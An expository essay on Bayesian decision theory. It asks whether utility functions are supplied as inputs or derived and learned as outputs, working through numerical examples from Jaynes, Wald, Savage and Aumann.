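# Whether utility functions are inputs or outputs in Bayesian decision theory

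## What it means for a utility function to be an input or an output

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Her probabilities measure how confident she is in each possible state of the world. Her utility function gives each outcome a number, and if she is rational, she prefers the option with the higher expected utility. She revises her probabilities by a standard rule when she gets new evidence, but decision theorists have no agreed rule for revising utilities. They also disagree about where utilities come from. Someone may have to supply them from outside, or they may follow from the agent's preferences. She may also be able to learn and correct them, much as she corrects a mistaken belief.

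### One decision, with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory through a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She can choose between two acts, taking it or leaving it at home. She can't control which of two states of the world occurs, rain or no rain. The act and the state together determine the outcome. Her probability for rain is 0.6, and the example lists her utility for each outcome.

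| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does *A*:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. (Philosophers dispute how to read $P_A$ when an act is itself evidence about the state of the world. The walker's choice has no bearing on the weather, and the rival readings agree here.)

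Ranking the three outcomes would not have been enough to settle the choice. If their utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, being dry and free would still rank first and being wet last, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. It does not depend on the zero and unit of the scale, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each (a positive linear transformation) leaves every comparison between acts unchanged.

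### What evidence moves

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of evidence *E*:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(H\mid E)$ is the posterior, and $P(E\mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. An agent who conditions on $E$ adopts the posterior as her new probability for $H$.

Suppose the walker listens to a forecaster who has announced dry weather before 25% of rainy days and 87.5% of dry days. Today he announces dry weather. The prior probability of that announcement was 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.5. Rain accounts for 0.15 of this, so her probability for rain falls to 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, against 5 for taking it, so she should leave it at home.

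The forecast raised the expected utility of leaving the umbrella from 4 to 7, but the utilities of being wet, encumbered or free did not change. Leaving the umbrella has instrumental value for her because she wants to do it for the sake of what may follow. Walking dry and unencumbered has final value because she wants it for itself. Everyone in the debate accepts that evidence changes instrumental value, since expected utility depends on probabilities, but they disagree about the utilities of final outcomes.

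A final outcome is one described so fully that no further fact would change how good it is for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is not final, because its value depends on the weather and a forecast would change it. The final outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", or something more specific if it also matters who the person is with.

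Under this definition, whenever a utility seems to have changed, a defender of fixed utilities can say that the outcome was underdescribed and that only a belief about its missing details has changed. The same encyclopedia entry raises a problem with this reply when it discusses preferences that look inconsistent. If theorists may split outcomes into more detailed ones whenever they need to, they can make any pattern of preference fit the theory, and the theory is no longer a standard that an agent could fail to meet.

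### Where the numbers come from

In the umbrella case, the utility function is an input in the plainest sense, because someone wrote down the utilities 5, 0 and 10 before the calculation began. Applied statisticians work the same way. *Outline of decision analysis*, from the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, has four steps. The analyst lists the possible outcomes and decisions, sets a probability distribution over outcomes for each decision, defines a utility function, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility. Observed data enter through the probability distribution, and none of the steps revises the utility function.

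In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2002) contrasts this textbook picture with its reverse. (He needed decision theory to explain what probability could mean if every possible result of a quantum measurement actually occurs.) The textbook picture takes probabilities and values as primitive inputs and derives a ranking of acts from them. Wallace objects that these primitives have no clear quantitative meaning. An agent values one outcome above another if she would rather have it, but that determines only the order of the outcomes. The umbrella case showed that two utility functions with the same order can lead to opposite choices.

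On the reverse picture the agent's preferences between acts go in, and the probabilities and values come out. The central device is a single equation. Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting *e* for certain and an act that yields *c* if event *A* happens and *d* if it does not. Then

$$\Pr(A)=\frac{V(e)-V(d)}{V(c)-V(d)}$$

where *V* is the value she puts on each consequence. A theorist who already has the values can use the equation to define the probability. One who already has the probability can use it to define the values, up to a choice of zero and unit. Either way one quantity still has to come from elsewhere. A representation theorem removes that dependence by proving that preferences which obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility; the best known, Leonard Savage's, yields probabilities and utilities together.

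Wallace acknowledges that, after this reversal, an agent can no longer rely on the expected-utility rule to always tell her what to do, because the rule only constrains her preferences. On this view, someone who chooses to jump into an alligator pit is unusual but breaks no rule. She would break a rule if her preferences were circular, for example if she would rather face alligators than snakes, snakes than scorpions, and scorpions than alligators.

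The two pictures are less opposed in practice than they sound, because the same utility can be an output of one calculation and an input to another. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, her indifference gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4 as an output. Suppose a travel agent then offers her two gambles she has never thought about, an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok or an even chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative in both. With the 3/4 as an input, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 and the second has 0.5, so she should take the first. Wallace makes the general point that a theorist needs to know a substantial part of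 an agent's preferences to fix her probabilities and values, which then determine the rest of her preferences.

Whether a utility function is an input depends on the procedure in question. It can also be the output of statistical estimation, which works quite differently from a representation theorem. Suppose a friend knows that the walker thinks rain 60 per cent likely, but does not know whether her utilities for taking the umbrella, getting wet without it and staying dry without it are 5, 0 and 10 or 4, 2 and 8. The friend gives the two sets equal probability and assumes that the walker chooses the option with lower expected utility one time in ten. If she leaves the umbrella at home, the likelihood of that choice is 0.1 on the first set and 0.9 on the second, so the friend's probability for the second set rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A theorist using a representation theorem needs a rich and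 orderly set of preferences, whereas the friend can use a single fallible choice but must supply a prior. A person can also estimate her own utilities this way, as in Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, where the agent is uncertain about her own tastes. In both cases somebody's belief about a utility function changes, though the function itself may stay the same.

Some philosophers think that an agent can also arrive at her utilities by reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who still has the aversion to luxury goods that he acquired in a poor childhood. Brandt thought the man could overcome it by telling himself firmly, and perhaps repeatedly, that his situation had changed. Critics reply that the example conflates two cases. If the man avoids luxuries because he believes they will ruin him, reflection corrects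 that belief, and the aversion was always instrumental. If the aversion has become a trait that no longer depends on any belief, he can accept that he is rich and still dislike luxuries, and it is not obvious that he has made a mistake.

### Learning a value and changing one

Brandt's critics rely on a distinction between learning a value and changing one, and much of the debate depends on it. An agent learns a value when she becomes better informed about a standard of value she already held. She changes a value when she comes to hold a different standard, whether or not she has a reason for it. Someone who switches to fluoride toothpaste after hearing that fluoride prevents cavities has learned something, but her standard, healthy teeth, is the same as before. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, give the example of a child who wanted to be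 a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. Learning about the two jobs may explain some of that shift, but they doubt that learning explains all such shifts.

Decision theorists have traditionally allowed preferences to change only through learning. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, and they propose a model without that restriction. Ordinary life and physiology both provide evidence against the traditional view. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences cites correlations between blood sugar and feeding and between hormones and sexual behaviour. The correlation between hormones and behaviour shows that something other than reasoning influences people's choices. But this evidence is not decisive, because a defender of fixed utilities can include the bodily state in the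 description of the outcome, so that eating while hungry and eating while full become different outcomes with constant utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental preferences change, but they acknowledge that the question is open to debate.

### The martingale condition

Beliefs obey a condition that helps to separate the two cases. The martingale condition is the requirement that the present estimate equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. For probabilities it follows from the probability calculus. Let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the pieces of evidence the agent might get, exactly one of which she will get, and suppose she will condition on it. Then her expected posterior for *H* is

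$$\sum_i P(H\mid E_i)\,P(E_i)$$
$$=\sum_i P(H \wedge E_i)=P(H)$$

The forecaster has a 0.5 probability of announcing rain. If he does, the walker's probability for rain rises to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If he announces dry weather, it falls to 0.3. The average is 0.6, where she started. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcomes are not equally likely. An analyst begins undecided between the hypothesis that a coin is fair and the hypothesis that its bias could be anything. After five successes in a row, her probability for the second hypothesis is about 0.84. A sixth success, which she thinks about 80 per cent likely, would raise it to about 0.90, and a failure would lower it to about 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the small rise and the large fall cancel exactly.

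An agent who meets the condition can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. The essay *polarization is not standard bayesian* applies this to politics, arguing that people sorted into like-minded social circles can often predict which way their opinions will drift, which an agent who updates by conditioning could not do.

The condition is weak on its own. A walker who ignored the forecaster would stay at 0.6 whatever he announced, and her later probabilities would still average 0.6. Metodiev and colleagues prove that only Bayes' rule will work, but their proof requires the balance to hold within every event the agent might learn and assumes that she updates on those events by Bayes' rule. They acknowledge the assumption but deny that it makes the argument circular.

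With utilities held fixed, the expected utility of any one act now equals the average of its possible expected utilities after the forecast. Leaving the umbrella will then be worth 7 or 1, which averages to the 4 it is worth now. Having the choice becomes more valuable, though, because the walker can pick the better act after hearing the forecast. That act will be worth 7 or 5, for an average of 6, compared with the 5 she can secure today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits I. J. Good with a general result, published in 1967, that an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision.

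The condition is harder to apply to the utilities of final outcomes, partly because utilities have no natural scale. Suppose the traveller thinks she is equally likely to later place Bangkok 3/4 or 1/4 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, their average puts Bangkok halfway. Multiplying the first function by 4 and adding 1 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the averages become 0.5 for Amsterdam, 2.125 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff, which puts Bangkok 65 per cent of the way up. The average is therefore undefined until someone puts the two functions on a common scale.

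Given a common scale, an agent who is learning a value should meet the condition, because she is estimating a fixed quantity and the two-line proof applies to her estimate. No such proof applies to an agent whose values will change. A man who is certain he will find out tomorrow that his meat has spoiled should not eat it tonight. If he is certain only that he will lose his taste for meat in old age, he can eat it tonight without any inconsistency in his beliefs. Anyone who thinks he should hold back needs a further principle to explain why his later tastes should count against his present ones.

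## The loss function a statistician must supply

Statisticians usually express a utility function as a loss function, which gives a number to each combination of a decision and a state of the world. Lower numbers are better, so a loss is a utility with its sign reversed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes explained why an inspector needs a loss function in *Decision theory, historical background* (2003), a chapter of his textbook on probability. His inspector, an imaginary robot, tests items from a batch and must decide whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another item. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the batch is bad. Jaynes pointed out that probability theory doesn't determine how high that probability must be before the robot should reject the batch, because this also depends on the losses from wrong decisions and further tests.

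### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose that one batch in ten is bad, and that 30 per cent of the items in a bad batch are defective, compared with 10 per cent in a good one. An inspector draws one item and finds that it is defective. Her probability that the batch is bad rises from 0.1 to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.1}=0.25$$

She can't act on this figure alone. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a bad batch and *r* the cost of rejecting a good one, and suppose the right decisions cost nothing. If the batch is bad with probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of *pa* and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*r*. She should therefore reject when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*, which rearranges to

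$$p>\frac{r}{a+r}$$

If accepting a bad batch costs £8,000 in refunds and repairs, and rejecting a good one wastes £2,000 of stock, the statistician should reject a batch when her probability that it is bad exceeds 0.2. At a probability of 0.25 she should reject, for an expected cost of £1,500 instead of £2,000. If the customer offers to pick out the defective items himself, which halves the cost of accepting a bad batch to £4,000, the threshold rises to 1/3. With the same evidence and the same posterior, she should now accept, because accepting has an expected cost of £1,000 and rejecting still has one of £1,500.

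The costs also determine whether she should test a second item. Her probability that the batch is bad would rise to 0.5 if the item were defective and fall to about 0.21 if it were sound. When accepting a bad batch costs £8,000, both figures are above the threshold of 0.2, so she would reject either way and the test is worth nothing. When it costs £4,000, she would reject after a defective item and accept after a sound one. The test would then lower her expected cost from £1,000 to £850, so she should pay up to £150 for it.

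The rule for rejecting can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{bad})}{P(E\mid \text{good})}\times\frac{a}{r}>1$$

With the first pair of costs the product is 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 4/3, and with the second it is 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3. Doubling the prior odds has the same effect on the product as doubling the cost ratio, so someone who saw only the inspector's decision could not tell whether she thought bad batches were common or costly. The difference appears when more evidence comes in. A second defective item multiplies her odds by 3 again but leaves the cost ratio unchanged. She then uses the new odds in every other decision that depends on the batch, such as whether to repair the machine that made it.

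### Wald's theory and Jaynes's

The statistician Abraham Wald wanted to put statistics on a new foundation that did without the priors of Bayes and Laplace. He compared rules for making decisions by their expected loss in each possible state of the world. Here are three rules the inspector could follow after testing one item, with the original costs:

| Rule | Expected loss if the batch is good | Expected loss if it is bad | Average, if one batch in ten is bad |
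|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the test shows | £0 | £8,000 | £800 |
| Reject if the item is defective | £200 | £5,600 | £740 |
| Reject whatever the test shows | £2,000 | £0 | £1,800 |

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. All three of these rules are admissible, so the inspector needs a prior as well as the first two columns of figures to choose between them. If one batch in ten is bad, she should reject only when the item is defective. If half were bad, the averages would be £4,000, £2,900 and £1,000, and she should reject everything.

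Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, took Wald's work to have vindicated the approach it was meant to replace. He wrote that once the loss function, the sample and the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis are given, the only rational basis for choosing among admissible decisions is the prior probabilities. The theorems behind this claim have technical conditions. But the claim takes the loss function as given. Without the £8,000 and £2,000 figures, there would be no table, and no rule would count as admissible or inadmissible.

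Jaynes's own procedure also takes the priors from a formal rule and the loss function from the user. *An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) lists its six steps: the user enumerates the possible states, assigns priors by the rule, conditions on any further evidence, enumerates the possible decisions, specifies a loss function that expresses "what you want to accomplish", and makes the decision with the lowest expected loss.

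### Formal principles for priors and for losses

Jaynes thought that priors should not depend on anyone's personality. He criticised Savage's school for allowing two reasonable people with the same information to start from different priors, and proposed instead that anyone with the same information about two problems should assign both the same priors.

He offered two methods for meeting this requirement. Maximum entropy picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. In his example, a physicist wants to know where an impurity atom sits in a crystal, and knows only that in earlier cases a certain cosine of its position averaged 0.3. Maximum entropy gives the one distribution that satisfies this constraint and assumes nothing further. The second method uses changes that would leave the problem the same. Suppose two observers want to estimate the rate *λ* of some random event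 and know nothing about it, but their watches run at different speeds. Since they are equally ignorant, their priors should have the same form, and Jaynes showed that only a prior proportional to 1/*λ* meets this condition.

*Prior Probabilities* contains no such method for loss functions, and it is hard to see what the corresponding requirement would be. An inspector and her customer can share all their information about a batch, both reason well, and still disagree about how bad it would be to accept it. Copying the argument about the watches, by requiring that the loss from injuring a customer stay the same if two customers swap names, would assume a principle of impartiality, which is itself a value. If a change of time scale makes the problem look different to an observer, Jaynes could infer that she already knew something about the scale. But if swapping the names makes a difference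 to the inspector, she may just care more about one of the customers, and she would need the principle of impartiality to rule that out.

In the 2018 talk *Uncertainty in Loss Functions*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence treated the weights on the terms of a loss function as uncertain, used maximum entropy to maintain a distribution over them, and minimised the expected loss. Weighted least squares, a standard way of fitting a line when some data points count for more than others, is a special case. A formal principle can therefore determine how to spread weight over a set of loss terms, but it gives no reason for choosing those terms.

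Jaynes's methods also depend on their user's choices, which weakens the contrast. The user must first list the possible states and decide what the prior information is. Jaynes discussed a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound and sees one small sample dissolve in water. If she starts by treating every chance of dissolving as equally likely, her probability that the next sample will dissolve is only 2/3. Jaynes's prior for complete ignorance puts nearly all the weight on the extremes, so one success makes her almost certain the rest will dissolve. He thought the uniform prior was right for someone who already knew that both results were physically possible. He also conceded that his methods might not apply to every problem.

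### Coherence leaves both starting points open

One argument that values must be given is that coherence requires so little of them. Wallace's example is a person who jumps into an alligator pit. Similarly, a factory inspector who wants defective goods to reach her customers can assign a negative cost to accepting a bad batch. By the formula, she should then accept every batch, and she is malicious but coherent. Savage's theorem does not rule out her values, since it derives a utility function from preferences the agent already has and holds it fixed when she conditions on evidence. An agent also has a reason to protect her present aims from change, but she would have that reason whatever her aims were, so it cannot determine which aims she should have.

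This argument applies equally well to beliefs. An inspector who starts out 99 per cent sure that every batch is bad is coherent too, as long as she conditions on what she finds. That is why Jaynes wanted principles beyond coherence. Coherence doesn't supply an agent's first beliefs, yet nobody concludes from this that beliefs can't be learned. The argument does show that an agent has to start with some utility function, but she also has to start with some prior. If utilities are inputs in a way that probabilities are not, the difference must lie in how an agent revises them.

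### Shared evidence

Unlike loss functions, people's probabilities tend to move closer together as evidence comes in. Suppose two inspectors begin with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 that a batch is bad, and agree on how often defective items turn up in good and bad batches. If they test 20 items and find 6 defective, their probabilities rise to about 0.71 and 0.96. After 40 items, 12 of them defective, both are above 0.98.

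Suppose one of them assigns four times as much loss to accepting a bad batch as to rejecting a good one, while the other assigns twice as much. Their thresholds are 0.2 and 1/3, both before and after the tests. They will both reject the batch, because their probabilities are now far above both thresholds. Evidence can therefore lead people to the same decision even if they still disagree about the losses. It can't lead the malicious inspector to that decision, because the surer she is that a batch is bad, the more she wants to accept it.

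Convergence of opinion has limits of its own. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero will never raise it by conditioning, and people who disagree about the likelihoods can draw opposite lessons from the same evidence. Jaynes imagined a large population whose members have read different newspapers and so hold different beliefs, although each of them reasons correctly. They all receive one new piece of evidence. If they agree that it is *k* times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, a person whose probability was *x* moves to

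$$x'=\frac{kx}{1-x+kx}$$

Shared evidence moves everyone in the same direction, but the ratio between any two people's odds stays the same. After 40 items, one inspector's odds are still nine times the other's, and their probabilities are close only because both are close to 1. Jaynes found a distribution of opinion, proportional to 1/[*x*(1 − *x*)], in which the number of people in every range of belief is the same before and after the evidence. He used it to define complete ignorance. No real population has this distribution, since it would need infinitely many people at the extremes, but the example shows that a single piece of shared evidence need not reduce disagreement.

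Jaynes also blamed radically different priors for religious wars, but thought that people with different loss functions get along well because each has something the other wants. If he is right, people have little reason to want their loss functions to converge. The forum post *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions in Human Society* quotes his passage and replies that similar loss functions cause conflict only when each person wants things for herself. Two people who both want fewer customers injured, no matter who prevents the injuries, have good reason to cooperate. Another reader replied that the passage was about humans, not agents in general, and a third pointed out that even selfish people with identical tastes will trade if one has two left shoes and the other two right ones. The dispute matters for convergence because "I eat" and "you eat" are different outcomes, so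 two hungry people can seem to have the same tastes and still rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

The lack of convergence shows that utilities can't be learned only if no evidence bears on them. If two people agreed on how probable some experience would be under each hypothesis about what matters, Jaynes's formula would apply to their opinions about value just as it applies to their opinions about the batch. Convergence wouldn't prove much either, since people's values could also converge because they had seen the same advertising. The argument from convergence therefore depends on the claim that there are no likelihoods for hypotheses about value.

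### Hume and direction of fit

Hume's philosophy offers a reason to accept that claim. He wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". His modern followers, as Iain Law describes them in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, strictly separate beliefs from desires and hold that no belief will motivate a person to act unless she also has a desire. The encyclopedia entry *Direction of Fit* (2013) explains how some philosophers have tried to support Hume with the idea that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires have a world-to-mind direction.

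Suppose an inspector's log and the customer's specification both list the bolts in a batch as 10 millimetres wide, but the inspector measures one at 9 millimetres. She should correct the log, because it is meant to record what the bolts are like, but she should not correct the specification. If anything needs changing to match the specification, it is the bolt. If a utility function is like the specification, a mismatch with the world gives the agent a reason to act but no reason to revise the function.

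Hume's claim about motivation fits the batch problem. The inspector's belief that the batch is bad with probability 0.25 did not lead to a decision until she added the costs. This shows that she needs a loss function as well as a posterior, but not whether she could have learned the loss function. Someone can accept that every action requires a desire and still think that evidence can give people new desires or correct the ones they have.

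Direction of fit is supposed to close that gap, but it is a metaphor that philosophers have read in two ways. The descriptive reading is about how beliefs and desires behave. An inspector's belief that the bolts are 10 millimetres wide tends to disappear when she measures them and finds that they aren't, whereas her desire for 10-millimetre bolts tends to persist and make her send them back. That may be true, but a state that usually persists despite one kind of evidence could still change in response to another. On the normative reading, beliefs ought to change to fit the world and desires need not. This implies that evidence never requires anyone to revise a final value, but it comes close to restating the conclusion, and anyone who thinks that values can be learned will reject it.

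The metaphor also omits the difference between unsatisfied and mistaken desires. If the factory has no 10-millimetre bolts, the customer's desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. If those bolts won't fit his machine, his specification is wrong and he should change it. A Humean will say that he wanted the bolts only as a means to a working machine, so his mistake was about the means. Whether a desire for something as an end can be similarly mistaken is an open question. One proposal is that such a desire is, or corresponds to, a belief about what is good, which would give it the direction of fit of a belief. David Lewis tried to refute a version of this proposal with a formal proof.

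### The missing likelihood

The most direct argument that values must be given comes from Bayes' theorem. The inspector learned about the batch because the two hypotheses gave different probabilities to a defective item, 0.3 and 0.1. She could learn about the £8,000 in the same way, by looking at repair bills, because a cost in money is a means to other things and its size is a matter of fact. But suppose she has settled every fact about what a bad batch does, including how much pain it causes a customer, and asks how much that pain matters. Let *V* be the hypothesis that it is four times as bad as wasting a good batch, and *V*′ the hypothesis that it is only twice as bad. For any evidence *E*,

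$$\frac{P(V\mid E)}{P(V'\mid E)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(V')}\times\frac{P(E\mid V)}{P(E\mid V')}$$

A defective item is no more likely if *V* is true than if *V*′ is. The same seems to hold for any other observation she could make, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and her odds never change. Someone who doubts that *V* is either true or false will say that the ratio doesn't exist. Either way, the observations don't change her opinion about value.

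The argument fails as soon as she lets some fact count as evidence of value. Suppose she once accepted a batch that injured someone, and she remembers strongly regretting it. She thinks the probability that she would feel such regret is 0.9 if *V* is true and 0.3 if *V*′ is true. Remembering it therefore raises her probability for *V* from 0.5 to 0.75. If wasting a good batch counts as one unit of loss on both hypotheses, the expected loss from accepting a bad one rises from 3 units to 3.5, and her threshold for rejecting falls from 0.25 to about 0.22. If the present batch has a 0.25 probability of being bad, she was indifferent before she considered her regret, and now she should reject it.

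The calculation is ordinary conditioning, but the 0.9 and the 0.3 are hard to justify. The walker in the umbrella example could trust her forecaster because she had compared his announcements with the weather. The inspector can't compare her past regrets with how much the injuries really mattered, because she has no separate record of that. A defender of learning could reply that physicists have no separate record of electrons either. They trust their instruments because the whole theory, electrons included, predicts what they observe. But a psychologist could predict the inspector's regrets just as well from her upbringing and temperament, without referring to how much the injuries really mattered.

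How serious this is depends on what *V* is about. If *V* is about the inspector herself, for example what she would prefer after living with the results of both kinds of mistake, then it is a psychological hypothesis, and regret can be ordinary evidence about a value she already held. If *V* is about how much the injury matters regardless of what anyone would prefer, then her assumption that regret is a guide to it is itself a value judgement, which she has to bring to the problem along with her prior.

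## Savage's theorem: utilities derived from preferences

The inspector could not learn how much an injury matters without first assuming what would count as evidence. Economists have mostly avoided this problem by deriving utilities from preferences, so nobody has to supply the numbers or find evidence for them.

### Measuring utilities with gambles

The traveller's utility for Bangkok came from a standard gamble between her best and worst outcomes. It was the probability of the best outcome at which she valued the gamble as highly as Bangkok itself. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern provided axioms for this method in 1944.

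Suppose a woman can win any amount from $0 to $100, and we set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. She is indifferent between $25 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $100, and between $64 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $100. Her utilities are therefore 0.5 for $25 and 0.8 for $64. A coin toss for $64 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should prefer a certain $25, even though the toss pays $32 on average.

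The calculation relies on the independence axiom. An agent who prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer a mixture of A and a third gamble, C, to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. The woman can therefore replace the $64 in the coin toss with the 80 per cent chance of $100 that she values equally, which leaves her a 40 per cent chance of $100. She must also rank all gambles consistently, and no outcome can be so bad that she would refuse even the smallest risk of it.

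The standard gamble requires probabilities that everyone already knows. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed objective probabilities and derived subjective utilities, while Savage found axioms that yield both subjective probabilities and subjective utilities. He drew on work from the 1920s by Bruno de Finetti in Italy and Frank Ramsey in Cambridge.

Ramsey first looked for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself. If she is indifferent between winning $100 when a hidden card is red and winning it when the card is black, she must think the colours equally likely. If she values either bet at $25, then the utility of $25 is halfway between those of $0 and $100. If she values an even bet between $25 and $100 at $56.25, the utility of that sum is three-quarters of the way up. Ramsey could then use these utilities to measure other probabilities.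 If she values a promise of $100 if it rains at $56.25, her probability for rain is 0.75.

Savage's theorem, published in 1954, does not need a special proposition as its starting point. In his framework, an act assigns a prize to every state of the world, and the agent ranks all possible acts. Besides a consistent ranking and some technical conditions, Savage required two things that matter here. The first is the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same prize in some of the states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that prize is.

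The second is state-independence, which Savage divided between two axioms. If the agent prefers one prize to another, she must also prefer it given any event that she does not treat as negligible. And if she would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is $100, she must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is $9. Savage proved that an agent who obeys all the axioms prefers act *f* to act *g*, or is indifferent, exactly when

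$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is the prize that *f* gives in state *s*. He also proved that, if the utility of a prize is the same in every state, only one probability function *P* will do, and that the utility function *u* is unique up to a positive linear transformation. (His axioms require infinitely many states, so each state in a small example stands for a large group of them.)

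### What evidence does in Savage's framework

A farmer must sow barley or rice before she knows what the weather will be. The table lists her probabilities and her utilities for the harvests.

| | Drought (0.2) | Ordinary year (0.3) | Flood (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Rice | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Barley has an expected utility of 3 and rice 5.7, so she prefers rice. Let *E* be the event that there is no flood. Savage finds her preference conditional on *E* by altering both acts so that they give the same prize outside *E*. Suppose a flood would ruin either crop, leaving her with 0. The altered barley is still worth 3, but the altered rice is worth only 1.2, so she prefers barley given *E*. The sure-thing principle guarantees that any other shared prize would give the same answer. If a flood instead brought her a payment worth 10 whichever crop she had sown, both totals would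 rise by 5 and she would still prefer barley.

In general, the terms outside *E* cancel, and she prefers *f* to *g* given *E*, or is indifferent, when

$$\sum_{s\in E}P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_{s\in E}P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Dividing both sides by $P(E)$ turns each probability into a conditional one:

$$\sum_{s\in E}P(s\mid E)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_{s\in E}P(s\mid E)\,u(g(s))$$

The utility function is the same as before. For the farmer, conditioning on *E* gives drought a probability of 0.4 and an ordinary year 0.6, so barley has an expected utility of 6 and rice 2.4.

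The farmer already has this conditional preference about altered acts before she learns anything. Suppose a reliable forecast then rules out a flood. Decision theorists call her dynamically consistent if her new preferences match her old conditional ones. If they do, she sows barley, and only her probabilities have changed.

One argument for dynamic consistency is that it protects the farmer from paying twice. Suppose she now prefers to sow barley if the forecast rules out a flood, but expects to want rice once she hears that forecast. Today she would pay a neighbour to make sure she sows barley in that case. After the forecast, she would pay him again to let her sow rice, which she could have done without making either payment. She loses money, but that doesn't show that her later preference is mistaken. She may have come to enjoy growing rice for its own sake, and would then think the second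 payment well spent.

Savage's axioms govern preferences at a single time, so a farmer whose tastes change in this way can obey all of them both before and after the forecast. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that evidence leaves her utilities unchanged. Dynamic consistency assumes this by requiring her preferences after the forecast to agree with the utilities she had before it.

State-independence has a different role in the result, which is to let the theorist speak of the utility of a prize without mentioning the state in which the farmer gets it. Suppose fuel is worth 8 to her in a flood, when she has to pump out her fields, and 2 otherwise. With an even chance of a flood, the expected utility of fuel is 5, and it falls to 2 when the forecast rules a flood out. The derivation still works if we write $u(f(s),s)$ for the utility of a prize in a state, and the forecast doesn't change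 the utility of fuel in a flood or in a dry year. But fuel no longer has a single utility that stays fixed as the evidence changes.

If everything came to matter twice as much to the farmer, her utilities would all double but her choices would stay the same, so her preferences could not reveal the change. Orderly conditional preferences also don't guarantee that a utility function on consequences exists. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* shows that a player whose preferences are governed by such a function must satisfy certain restrictions, but it gives a counterexample in which a player satisfies those restrictions without having such a function.

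### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known challenge to state-independence is in a private letter by Robert Aumann, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon and that his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

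In one version, Mr Smith thinks success and failure equally likely, but if his wife dies he will enjoy everything half as much. A prize of *x* dollars has a utility of *x* if she lives and *x*/2 if she dies. Winning $60 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 to him, and winning $100 if it fails is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so he takes the first bet. A man who thinks success has a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in both cases also takes the first bet, because he values the two bets at 40 and 33.3. These two men agree about every bet, and so does a third who is 90 per cent sure that his wife will live but would find money far more valuable if she died.

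| Probability of success | Utility of $*x* if she lives | Utility of $*x* if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | *x* | *x*/2 |
| 2/3 | *x* | *x* |
| 0.9 | *x* | 4.5*x* |

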